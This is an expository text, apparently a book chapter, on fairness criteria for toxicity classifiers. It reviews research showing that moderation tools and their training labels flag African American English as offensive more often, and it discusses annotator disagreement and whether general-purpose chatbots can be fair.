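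The base rates may themselves be wrong, because they depend on someone's judgement of each case. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example misread 100 harmless posts by group A as offensive, and the tool, having learned from similar judgements, flagged all 100. These mistakes would appear in the table as true positives. Counting them correctly gives group A 300 true positives and 200 false positives. Its false positive rate rises from 20% to 33%, its precision drops from 80% to 60%, and its base rate falls from 50% to 40%. The biased labels hid part of the unfairness and made the group look worse behaved than it was, and no criterion that compares verdicts with labels can detect this.

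### Silencing some people and exposing others

Choosing a fairness criterion for a moderation tool partly means choosing whom to protect, because a false positive silences the author of a harmless post, while a false negative doesn't harm the post's author but leaves other people exposed to abuse.

The table groups posts by author, which is the right way to find out whether the tool silences one group more than another. With this grouping, equal recall means only that abusive authors in both groups are equally likely to be caught. To find out whom the tool leaves unprotected, an auditor has to group the offensive posts by target and compare recall across targets. Precision matters most to a human moderator who reviews the flagged posts. If flags on one group's posts are wrong more often, the moderator has reason to trust those flags less.

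The false positive rate for each group of writers matters most when a tool deletes posts automatically, because nobody corrects its mistakes. If people check every flag, a wrong one may cause only a delay, and missed abuse becomes the larger concern. Jigsaw discouraged fully automatic use of Perspective, but a website with few staff may still delete every post that scores above a cut-off.

When a platform raises the cut-off, it flags fewer harmless posts but misses more abuse. Some of the errors in Hartmann and colleagues' audit may come from poor cut-offs rather than poor scores. On ToxiGen, a random hateful statement had an 82.9% chance of getting a higher Perspective score than a random harmless one (a measure called AUC). Perspective's accuracy was 61.6%, which is low for scores that rank statements so well, and a lower cut-off would have caught more of the hateful ones. The auditors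 ask providers for better guidance on setting cut-offs.

Reporting only one kind of error can make a bad tool look protective. In a set of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, 200 were toxic and 200 were harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. It must therefore have caught at least 185 of the toxic statements, which is excellent recall, but it must also have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. A platform using such a filter would have blocked almost any mention of Jews.

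Hardt and colleagues propose equalizing error rates after training by giving each group its own cut-off. A bank may know which group a loan applicant belongs to, but a moderation service usually receives only text. It would have to guess the author's group from the writing, and dialect is a poor guide to race. Setting cut-offs by dialect would avoid guessing the author's race, but the service would still have to recognize dialects reliably, including in posts that mix two of them.

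### Text about a group and text by a group

A tool's results can look entirely different when sorted by the group a text is about than when sorted by the group its author belongs to. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) make this distinction central in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. They reserve the term "empirical fairness" for equal performance across the people who use a system. Many tests that researchers call fairness tests instead measure performance on sentences that mention different groups.

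Their example is coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a program that associates farmers with men may choose the nurse. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared a program's performance on sentences about women and about men. Cabello and colleagues would instead test fairness by comparing performance on sentences written by women and by men, or on sentences read by women and by men. A program could perform badly on sentences about female farmers and still work equally well for female and male writers, if both write about farmers equally often and in the same way.

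Tests on text about a group are much easier to run than tests on text written by its members. Hartmann and colleagues took neutral sentences, changed only the group named in them, and compared the scores, which required no information about any author. Testing text by a group requires knowing who wrote each item, or at least in which dialect, and few collections of text record that. This difficulty may explain part of the imbalance in the research.

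If a filter removed the post "ill see they ass monday", which a speaker of AAE wrote about a hairdresser after a missed appointment, that would clearly be a case of unfairness in a task. The post names no social group, so auditors could not find the problem by swapping group names. They would have to compare false positive rates by dialect, and studies of real classifiers have found higher rates for tweets in AAE.

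An insult aimed at Black people is text about a group, and its author could be anyone. One statement in ToxiGen ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming any group. If a filter misses it, the error doesn't harm the author, so comparing the filter's results by author would not reveal unfairness towards Black people. But Black people also read what the filter lets through, and it serves them worse if it stops insults against everyone else but not these. Cabello and colleagues allow for this when they mention sentences that people read, though they note that researchers rarely have data on readers. Errors on text about a group therefore count as task-level unfairness when they harm members of that group. It is less clear that errors in the coreference test harm anyone.

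Dyslexic writers present the opposite case. Cabello and colleagues point out that a system may serve them worse even if the training text includes their fair share of writing, because their spelling varies more. If most people spell a word one way and dyslexic writers spell it in five, a model sees each of those five spellings far less often and learns less about it. This can happen even if the model has learned no stereotype of dyslexic people, or anything else about them as a group. The argument is based on how models learn rather than on a measurement, but it shows that a model can serve a group unfairly without prejudice in its training text. A model that has seen too little AAE can serve AAE speakers worse for the same reason.

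Posts can also be both by and about the same group. A Black user who describes a racist encounter may have to repeat the words the other person used. According to *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), Facebook and Nextdoor have reportedly removed posts in which Black users recounted their own experiences of racism. Hartmann and colleagues similarly found that all the services they audited tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that challenge hate speech. A stricter filter would catch more insults against Black people but probably also remove more posts in which they describe racism, so no single number could show whether it had become fairer to them.

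### Can a chatbot be fair?

A confusion table needs a fixed task, a correct answer and a defined population of cases. A general-purpose chatbot has none of these. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for this reason, nobody can make such a system fair in general, even by one non-trivial criterion. This claim goes further than the earlier results of Kleinberg and Chouldechova, which showed only that several criteria conflict with each other.

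They argue that a model's fairness depends on the population it is used on. A court can check a risk score against defendants in its own district, but equal error rates there do not guarantee equal rates in another district with a different mix of people. They cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no useful model can be fair across every population it might be used on. A chatbot has users from everywhere, and its training text is not a sample of people from any identifiable place.

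Different uses also call for different treatment of the same fact. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know it, and someone drafting an email about harassment at work may need the chatbot to take into account the role gender played. Removing information about gender from the model would help with the loan but make the model worse at the other two tasks. Developers also cannot hide users' personal details from a language model, because models can infer an author's age, sex and location from ordinary posts, and deleting every clue from the training text would leave much of it meaningless.

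A product that combines several models can produce unfair results even if each model passes a fairness test on its own. Many products pass the output of one model to another, for instance from a chatbot to an image generator.

These are good reasons to distrust any unqualified claim that a chatbot is fair, but weaker grounds for using the word "impossibility". Anthis and colleagues did not develop their argument mathematically, and they accept that new criteria designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the problem. They also leave open how close a real system could come to satisfying the existing criteria. And when an employer uses a chatbot to sort applications into two piles, the chatbot is doing an ordinary classification task, to which every criterion in this section applies.

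A chatbot also makes something like a yes-or-no decision when it chooses whether to refuse a request. Testers can give it a set of harmless requests in AAE and in SAE and measure how often it refuses in each, which is effectively a false positive rate. For questions with good and bad answers, they can compare the quality of the answers. For example, they could ask the gardener's question about tomatoes that "be dying" in both varieties and have a horticulturist grade the advice.

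Anthis and colleagues criticize tests that only rewrite a prompt from SAE into AAE, because people from different groups differ in more than writing style. They may ask about different things or give different details. The objection is sound for a test of how well a chatbot serves African Americans overall, but a test of whether dialect alone lowers the quality of the answer should keep the content the same.

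Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. When a parent asks for a bedtime story about a child who becomes an engineer, the child could be a girl or a boy. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for patterns across many texts instead of judging each one separately. They asked nine models for bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary software users and short texts for learners of English. Each prompt named one of 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers, and the researchers collected at least 30 texts for each occupation and task.

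They then computed three measures. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between male and female characters, with 0 as the ideal. Skew is the average lean towards men, and stereotype is the average lean towards whichever sex is more common in the occupation. If all 40 jobs follow the stereotype, with every future engineer a boy and every future nurse a girl, neutrality and stereotype are both 1, their worst value, but skew is 0. If every character is a boy, neutrality and skew are 1 and stereotype is 0. As with the error rates, the scores are not much use until a developer decides which pattern matters.

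A model's ranking on one task barely predicted its ranking on another. The rank correlation, averaged over the three measures, was 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. Scores from a standard short test of word probabilities, with phrases such as "accountant is", were hardly better predictors of the results of the longer tasks. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves rather than using prompts from real parents or teachers.

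Lum and colleagues measured how models portray women and men in text. They did not test whether women who use the models get worse stories than men do, or whether the stories narrowed any child's ambitions. Still, the low correlations fit the argument that fairness has to be checked separately for each use. Lum and colleagues warn language teachers not to choose a model by these results, even the results for language exercises, because a teacher who wants balanced examples needs to test the model on the material she plans to create.

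## How African American English comes to be flagged as offensive

People who build toxicity classifiers often train them on posts that others have collected and labelled, so a fault in one popular collection can spread to many tools. In 2019 Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets. Thomas Davidson and colleagues published the first in 2017. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech, and had crowdworkers label 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published the second in 2018. They began with random tweets, added some with negative sentiment that contained Hatebase terms, and had workers label about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

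### Inferring dialect from words

Neither collection records an author's dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with the model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor built from tweet locations and census figures and published in 2016. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that Blodgett and colleagues identified words typical of neighbourhoods with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. From these words, the model estimates what share of a tweet's language belongs to each group. Researchers commonly treat a tweet as AAE if the Black share exceeds 80%, and as "white-aligned" if the white share does. White-aligned tweets are not always in SAE, since white Americans also use slang and regional dialects.

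Tweets with a high Black share tend to have the spellings and grammar that linguists have described in AAE, which is a good reason to trust the model on average. It is much less reliable on single tweets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) prints some of its estimates, including two for tweets with too little grammar to reveal a dialect. The model rated a tweet consisting only of "Smh" (short for "shaking my head") as 90% AAE, and a cheer for a college football team that begins "Roll Tide Roll!!!" as 97.5% white.

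If people in mostly Black areas use certain swear words more often, the model will associate those words with AAE, and annotators may label the same words offensive. As Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, this would build in some correlation between AAE and offensiveness.

### From labels to false positives

The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta collection (0.35). Its correlations with the most severe labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful".

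To see whether single words explained the correlations, Sap and colleagues left out all the tweets containing a given word, recalculated the correlations, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Without "n\*gga" and "n\*ggas", the correlation with "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05, so it depended mostly on one word and its plural. The correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, to 0.38, and no single word explained it, though a group of swear words together might.

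Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. The table gives the false positive rate for each label, which is the share of tweets without that label that the classifier marked as having it.

| Collection | Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
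| Davidson | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers wrongly labelled AAE tweets as offensive or abusive five to six times as often as white-aligned ones. Only the hate speech label in the Davidson collection was wrongly applied more often to white-aligned tweets. The classifiers also missed a larger share of the white-aligned tweets that they should have flagged. The Founta classifier, for example, did not flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

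The 46.3% false positive rate covers all AAE tweets without the offensive label, including those that annotators had put in the worse category of hate speech. A hateful tweet that the classifier called merely offensive therefore counts as a false positive, so the rate is not quite the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier flagged. Sap and colleagues did not publish a separate rate for tweets labelled "neither".

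### Higher accuracy, more false positives

The Davidson classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets, labeling 94.3% of them correctly compared with 87.5% of white-aligned tweets. A company that checked only accuracy would conclude that the tool served AAE speakers better.

The explanation is the mix of labels. Sap and colleagues did not publish the mix for each dialect, but their error rates are enough to work it out. Every wrong verdict is a false positive for exactly one label, so

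share of wrong verdicts = sum over all labels of (false positive rate for the label × share of tweets without the label)

For AAE tweets, the left-hand side is 5.7%. "Neither" and "hate speech" can contribute at most 1.1 + 0.8 = 1.9 points, which leaves at least 3.8 points for "offensive". With a false positive rate of 46.3%, this requires about 8% of the AAE tweets to lack the offensive label. Annotators had therefore labelled about 92% of them offensive. The equation is less decisive for white-aligned tweets. If 6% of them carried the hate speech label, as in the collection as a whole, then roughly half were labelled offensive. On that assumption, the results per 1,000 tweets look like this:

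| | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled offensive | 916 | about 490 |
| Not labelled offensive | 84 | about 510 |
| Wrongly called offensive | 39 | 46 |
| Other wrong verdicts | 18 | 79 |
| All wrong verdicts | 57 | 125 |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |

The classifier got nearly half of the 84 wrong, but 84 tweets have little effect on accuracy across 1,000. A program that labeled every AAE tweet offensive would be about 92% accurate, with a false positive rate of 100%.

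The 46.3% figure also has a weakness, because it comes from fewer than about 300 tweets. The test set held about 3,700 tweets in all, and by the same calculation, only about 300 of them would have lacked the offensive label even if every one had been in AAE.

### Tweets from outside the collections

The same pattern appeared when Sap and colleagues ran both classifiers on a much larger sample of 56 million tweets that nobody had labelled for offence. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier gave AAE tweets an average 24.6% probability of being abusive, compared with 11.4% for white-aligned tweets.

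They also used 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, including 374 African American and 3,184 white users. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. For "abusive", it was 10.8% and 7.4%. The ratio between the groups falls from about 2 to about 1.5, as one would expect if the classifiers react to dialect and many African Americans tweet partly or wholly in other varieties. This is the most convincing of the comparisons because the users' race came from a survey and not from the words the classifiers were judging.

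Davidson and colleagues widened the test to five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They selected accounts whose tweets had an average Black or white share of at least 80% in the dialect model. Averaging reduces the effect of errors on single tweets. The selected accounts supplied 1.1 million black-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. The table shows how often classifiers trained on each collection gave that collection's main negative label.

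| Collection | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The label "racism" was the exception. The Waseem and Hovy classifier gave it to fewer black-aligned than white-aligned tweets, and the Waseem classifier gave it equally often to both. But each classifier used it for well under 1% of tweets.

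The study also helps to separate inherent bias from other causes. Sap and colleagues' classifiers started from GloVe vectors, the same embedding in which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had found names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words, so associations learned before the task could have contributed to the false positives. Davidson and colleagues deliberately avoided pre-trained embeddings. Their classifiers added up a weight for each word or short phrase, and all the weights came from the labelled tweets. The gap was still about the same size, so labelled data can produce this unfairness without a language model.

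### Swear words, spelling and grammar

Black-aligned tweets contained "n\*gga" 15 times as often as white-aligned ones (2.25% of tweets against 0.15%) and "b\*tch" more than three times as often (1.7% against 0.5%). Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among tweets that shared one of these words. Most of the gaps shrank, and some reversed. The Davidson classifier labeled 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets with "n\*gga" as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. It labeled most of the others as offensive, so it flagged nearly every tweet with the word, whoever wrote it. Flagging the word equally for everyone still mainly affects the people who use it most.

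These two words can explain only part of the gap. The Davidson classifier gave one of its two negative labels to 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets, a difference of 13.8 points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, the two words would account for at most about 3.5 of those points. The rest must come from other words and phrases, some of them offensive and some perhaps not.

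Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to measure how much of the flagging was due to swearing in general. They used the language model BERT to train newer classifiers on the Davidson and Founta collections, and applied them to 50,000 tweets with an estimated AAE share of at least 90%. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of the tweets with milder words of similar meaning and classified those tweets again.

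| Label | With swear words | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly affect how the classifiers label tweets, above all as "hateful". Yet the Davidson classifier still called almost two-thirds of the cleaned-up tweets offensive, compared with 28.5% of all the AAE tweets. Some were still flagged because the rewriting was imperfect. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 rewritten tweets by hand, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. One of their examples still has a swear word inside a hashtag. Another turns "Brittany dry ass" into "Brittany dry butt", which both classifiers flagged as before.

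Grammar seemed to make little difference. Harris and colleagues searched the 50,000 tweets for four kinds of AAE grammar, such as habitual "be" and multiple negatives. For the three most common kinds, the Davidson classifier labeled 28% to 29% of the tweets offensive, almost the same rate as in the whole sample. The fourth kind appeared in only 138 tweets, and its rate was 25%.

This result does not rule out an effect of grammar. All the tweets had already scored high for AAE, so the study compared AAE tweets containing a certain feature with AAE tweets in general. A classifier that penalized the whole dialect equally would give the same result. The word lists also included "gonna" and "wanna", which speakers of many dialects use. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing each feature with its SAE equivalent.

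Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) give a few such pairs in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. The score rose from 0.03 to 0.76 with Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, and from 0.02 to 0.53 with a version designed to reduce bias. Neither sentence contains a swear word. These are hand-picked examples with an unusual spelling, so they show that a harmless spelling can raise a score, but not how often it does.

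In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) cite an earlier test in which four models classified harmless profanity almost perfectly but got most reclaimed slurs wrong. They suggest this was because the training data contained many harmless examples of ordinary profanity but few of slurs used in solidarity.

### Are the tweets equally offensive?

The comparisons on unlabelled tweets show bias only if tweets in the two dialects are about equally offensive. Sap and colleagues assume this in a footnote, and say that testing it would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity.

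Under some definitions of offensiveness, the assumption is false. If a swear word makes a tweet offensive regardless of how readers take it, the dialect with more swear words is more offensive, and the classifiers are partly right. The assumption is more plausible if a tweet has to insult or upset someone to count as offensive. Davidson and colleagues even expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racism and hate speech, because African Americans are often its targets.

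Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets on Twitter are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. The classifier trained on their collection flagged 17.8% of black-aligned tweets as abusive. If 3% of those tweets really were abusive and the classifier caught them all, about five out of six of its flags would still be wrong. For every flag to be right, black-aligned tweets would have to be abusive at about six times the highest estimate for Twitter as a whole. The numbers alone do not rule this out, because the selected black-aligned accounts produced only about 2% of the tweets in the dialect collection, too few to affect an average much. But the difference would be extraordinary, and the classifier also flagged 8.0% of white-aligned tweets, which suggests that it flags too many tweets in general.

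The labelled test sets do not depend on this assumption, because they compare each verdict with an annotator's judgement of the same tweet. But they are reliable only if the annotators judged both dialects equally well, and an experiment by Sap and colleagues casts doubt on that.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and asked crowdworkers whether each was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One set of workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw which dialect an AI system had detected, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third saw the author's likely race. Five workers rated each tweet in each version. Sap and colleagues counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, and reported these results for the AAE tweets:

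| Information given | "Yes", could offend anyone | Mean, anyone | Mean, the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 0.25 |

All the decreases are statistically significant except the one from 0.33 to 0.30. Since the tweets stayed the same, the annotators' offensiveness ratings must depend partly on what they knew about the author. The choice of question mattered even more. Without any extra information, workers said "yes" to 42.5% of the tweets when asked whether a tweet could be offensive to anyone, but to only 26.9% when asked whether it was offensive to them.

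The experiment also changed more than the workers' knowledge of the dialect. The instructions said that "n\*gga" and the ending "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, which nearly told workers how to rate some tweets. Workers may also have rated AAE more gently to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues note. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and nobody checked whether the lower ratings were closer to those of AAE speakers. The result is strong evidence that labels depend on context, but it is less clear that a short notice makes them correct.

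### Commercial and open tools since 2019

Sap and colleagues also queried Perspective in December 2018. Its toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson collection and 0.45 in the Founta collection, both of which researchers had assembled partly by searching for hate speech terms. In 100,000 random tweets, the correlation was only 0.06.

Resende and colleagues later tested Perspective and two versions of Detoxify on tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews. They counted the expressions in each text that appear in a dictionary of AAE, and controlled statistically for the text's grammar and types of words. In most settings, texts with more AAE expressions tended to receive higher toxicity scores, even when compared with texts of similar meaning. The effect was weaker in the interviews than in the online material.

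For other commercial services, the evidence is mostly indirect. The 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues covered Perspective and services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but sorted texts by the group they were about, not by dialect. On HateXplain, a set of short posts written by people, the services flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless posts. On longer comments from news sites, Perspective flagged 3% of harmless comments and Google's service flagged 58%. The services also tended to over-flag text about Black people and often relied on words such as "black". A service with so many false positives could treat AAE unfairly, but the audit cannot show whether any of them do.

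Ghimire tested toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition, on 10,000 tweets that Blodgett's dialect model classified as AAE and 10,000 that it classified as SAE. The mean toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE. On a separate score for identity-based hate, the means were 0.046 for AAE and 0.005 for SAE.

Ghimire calls the share of tweets above each cut-off a false positive rate, but this assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Nobody had read them to check, and the benchmark did not control for swearing, so it is unclear how much of the large difference in scores is error. The median score for AAE tweets was only about 0.05, so half of them scored very low and a minority with high scores raised the mean.

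Moderation is now moving to language models. *Policy Over Purpose*, by Chance and Chang (2026), tested eight language-model systems, including GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, on 300 posts containing slurs that some communities have reclaimed. On posts with the n-word, nearly all the systems agreed with annotators from the community less often than expected by chance.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) examined the filters that check prompts for image generators. One filter flagged harmless prompts in AAE too often, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful ones. The study compared AAE prompts with prompts containing deliberate typos and concluded that the filters react to features of the dialect itself. However, its AAE prompts were translated from SAE and may differ from what speakers write.

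Results from related tasks are similar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six language models judge whether a text is positive or negative. Their judgments differed between the AAE and SAE versions of a text in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the emotion classifier SpanEmo had a false positive rate of 25% on tweets with few AAE features and 60% on tweets with many. None of these studies measured how often a current language-model moderator flags ordinary, harmless posts in AAE, which is the figure most comparable with the 46.3% from 2019.

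### Where the fault enters

The problem begins with how the tweets were sampled. Davidson and colleagues explain that AAE was over-represented in the 2017 collection because some Hatebase terms common in AAE were also among the most frequent on Twitter. A search for such terms misses the many AAE tweets that don't contain them. Hatebase also lists "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", whose main meanings are harmless, so the search also collected inoffensive tweets about other subjects. Even if annotators labeled every tweet correctly, a classifier's training data would include few AAE tweets without a potentially offensive word.

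Annotation is a second source of bias. The crowdworkers for the 2017 collection were told to judge whole tweets, not particular words, yet they labelled about nine in ten AAE tweets offensive. Almost half of the workers who labelled the Founta collection were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether all of them knew English well enough for the task. Using expert annotators did not solve the problem either. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the Waseem collection, but a classifier trained on it still called black-aligned tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned tweets. Nobody outside Jigsaw can say how much annotation contributed to the bias in Perspective because, as Hartmann and colleagues note in their review of the service, Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were.

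Training can then exaggerate the pattern in the labels. Of every 1,000 AAE tweets in Sap and colleagues' test, annotators had called about 916 offensive. The classifier called 39 others offensive and can have missed at most 18 of the 916, so it called at least 937 offensive. Training rewards a classifier for matching as many labels as possible, and when an AAE tweet's wording is ambiguous, "offensive" is more likely to match. More data would not necessarily help. As Sabadin and colleagues point out, AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data, so the labels are also at fault.

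The last step is the cut-off, and a platform usually sets one for everyone. In Ghimire's benchmark, toxic-bert flagged more AAE than SAE at every cut-off except the extremes.

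## When people disagree about what is offensive

To count a classifier's false positives, someone must first decide which posts are harmless. A transcript can be checked against the words the speaker said, but offensiveness may have no such outside standard in the text alone. Jigsaw defined toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues object that the same comment can repel some readers and engage others, so the definition treats a reaction that varies between readers as a property of the words.

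Whether a word offends also depends on the speaker and the setting. Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, give the example of "autistic", which is an insult on most of Reddit but which members of the forum r/wallstreetbets use to describe themselves. They argue that wording typical of a community is unlikely to offend that community, because members tend to criticise whatever breaks their norms. They trained a model to recognise comments from African American forums, and it rated 45.5% of the posts labelled sexist in a 2016 collection as highly typical of those forums. This suggests that many of the labels ignored the community's norms. But a community can also get used to language that demeans some of its members, and that language can still harm them even if they hear it often.

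### The same posts, two sets of labels

Suppose that a platform tests a classifier on 100 posts, 50 in AAE and 50 in SAE. A group of readers who know only SAE labels every post, and then a group of AAE speakers labels them all again. The two groups agree about every SAE post and about 40 of the AAE posts. The other ten contain phrases such as "they ass", which the first group finds offensive and the second does not. The classifier flags 21 of the AAE posts, including nine of the disputed ones, and 13 of the SAE posts. These invented figures give two different results:

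| | Labels by SAE readers | Labels by AAE speakers |
|---|---|---|
| AAE posts labelled harmless | 30 | 40 |
| Harmless AAE posts flagged | 3 | 12 |
| False positive rate for AAE | 10% | 30% |
| SAE posts labelled harmless | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless SAE posts flagged | 4 | 4 |
| False positive rate for SAE | 10% | 10% |

The classifier flags the same posts in both columns, and neither group of readers labeled carelessly. Recall is 90% for both dialects with either set of labels. With the first set, the classifier meets equalized odds and its maker can call it fair. With the second, it is three times as likely to flag a harmless post in AAE as one in SAE.

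The 2019 study's false positive rate of 46.3% for tweets in AAE depends on its labels in the same way. By the estimate in the previous section, the classifier called at least 937 of every 1,000 AAE tweets offensive, and annotators labeled all but about 84 offensive. If AAE speakers judged 500 of the 1,000 inoffensive, the classifier would have flagged at least 437 of those, a false positive rate of at least 87%. The 500 is a guess, but it shows how much the rate could change if the same classifier were tested against different labels.

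### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them misread the post, and a majority vote is a good way to correct that. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) checked whether misreading could explain the disagreements in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that led them to choose that label. They disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set.

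In the test set, 43% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive, which makes no difference to a tool that flags both. In the rest, at least one worker chose "normal" and at least one did not, so the workers would disagree about whether flagging the post was a mistake. These posts make up more than a quarter of the test set.

Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that workers highlighted in posts that some labeled "hateful" and others "offensive". Pairs of workers who chose different labels had highlighted about as many of the same words as pairs who agreed. The workers who disagreed had apparently noticed the same things but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. The comparison did not cover posts that some workers considered normal, which matter more for false positives.

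Other evidence suggests that not every split vote is a clash of values. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed their disagreements. At first they gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers they accepted as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of a comment.

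### Annotators' beliefs

To study who disagrees with whom about what is offensive, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in AAE and had no swear words, including one that began "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". The other five had swear words but were neither in AAE nor about race. About 85% of the participants were white and 13% were Black.

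The participants also answered questions about their attitudes. One set, from an established psychological scale, measured what the researchers call racist beliefs, meaning denial that racial inequality exists or resentment of racial minorities. In a second study, closer to ordinary annotation work, 173 participants rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. The table shows how ratings changed as racist beliefs increased. The two columns use different statistics, so only their signs are comparable.

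| Posts | Rating | 641 people, 15 posts (correlation) | 173 people, 571 posts (regression coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Offensive | −0.51 | −0.13 |
| Anti-Black | Racist | −0.57 | −0.19 |
| AAE | Offensive | not significant | 0.13 (borderline) |
| AAE | Racist | 0.09 | not significant |

People with stronger racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist in both studies. In the larger group, the correlation with racism ratings was −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in those ratings. For AAE, the correlation was 0.09, so they account for less than 1%. The second study found no significant link between racist beliefs and racism ratings of AAE, and only a borderline link with offensiveness ratings. The paper's summary says that people who scored high for racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. Some of the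 results support this, but the summary gives little idea of how weak the links are.

Political views predicted ratings somewhat better. In the second study, conservatives rated posts in AAE as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters recognised the dialect as Black and regarded any reference to race as racist. The first study's results may also have been weak because its five AAE posts were so mild that raters probably had little to disagree about.

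The researchers expected white participants to find AAE more offensive than Black participants did, but found no significant difference in the larger group. This counts against the explanation that classifiers flag AAE because white people labelled the data. But the study grouped participants by race, not by whether they spoke AAE, and knowledge of the dialect may matter more than race.

### Annotators' identities

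Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, used a much larger set of texts to test how raters' identity affects their ratings. They recruited three groups of American raters: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control group who identified as neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, producing 382,500 sets of ratings. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and another third mentioned LGBTQ people.

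Overall, African American raters were no more or less likely than the control group to call a comment toxic. They were slightly more likely to see an attack on someone's identity and slightly less likely to see an insult. The largest difference was for threats, where their odds of seeing one were about 1.4 times the control group's.

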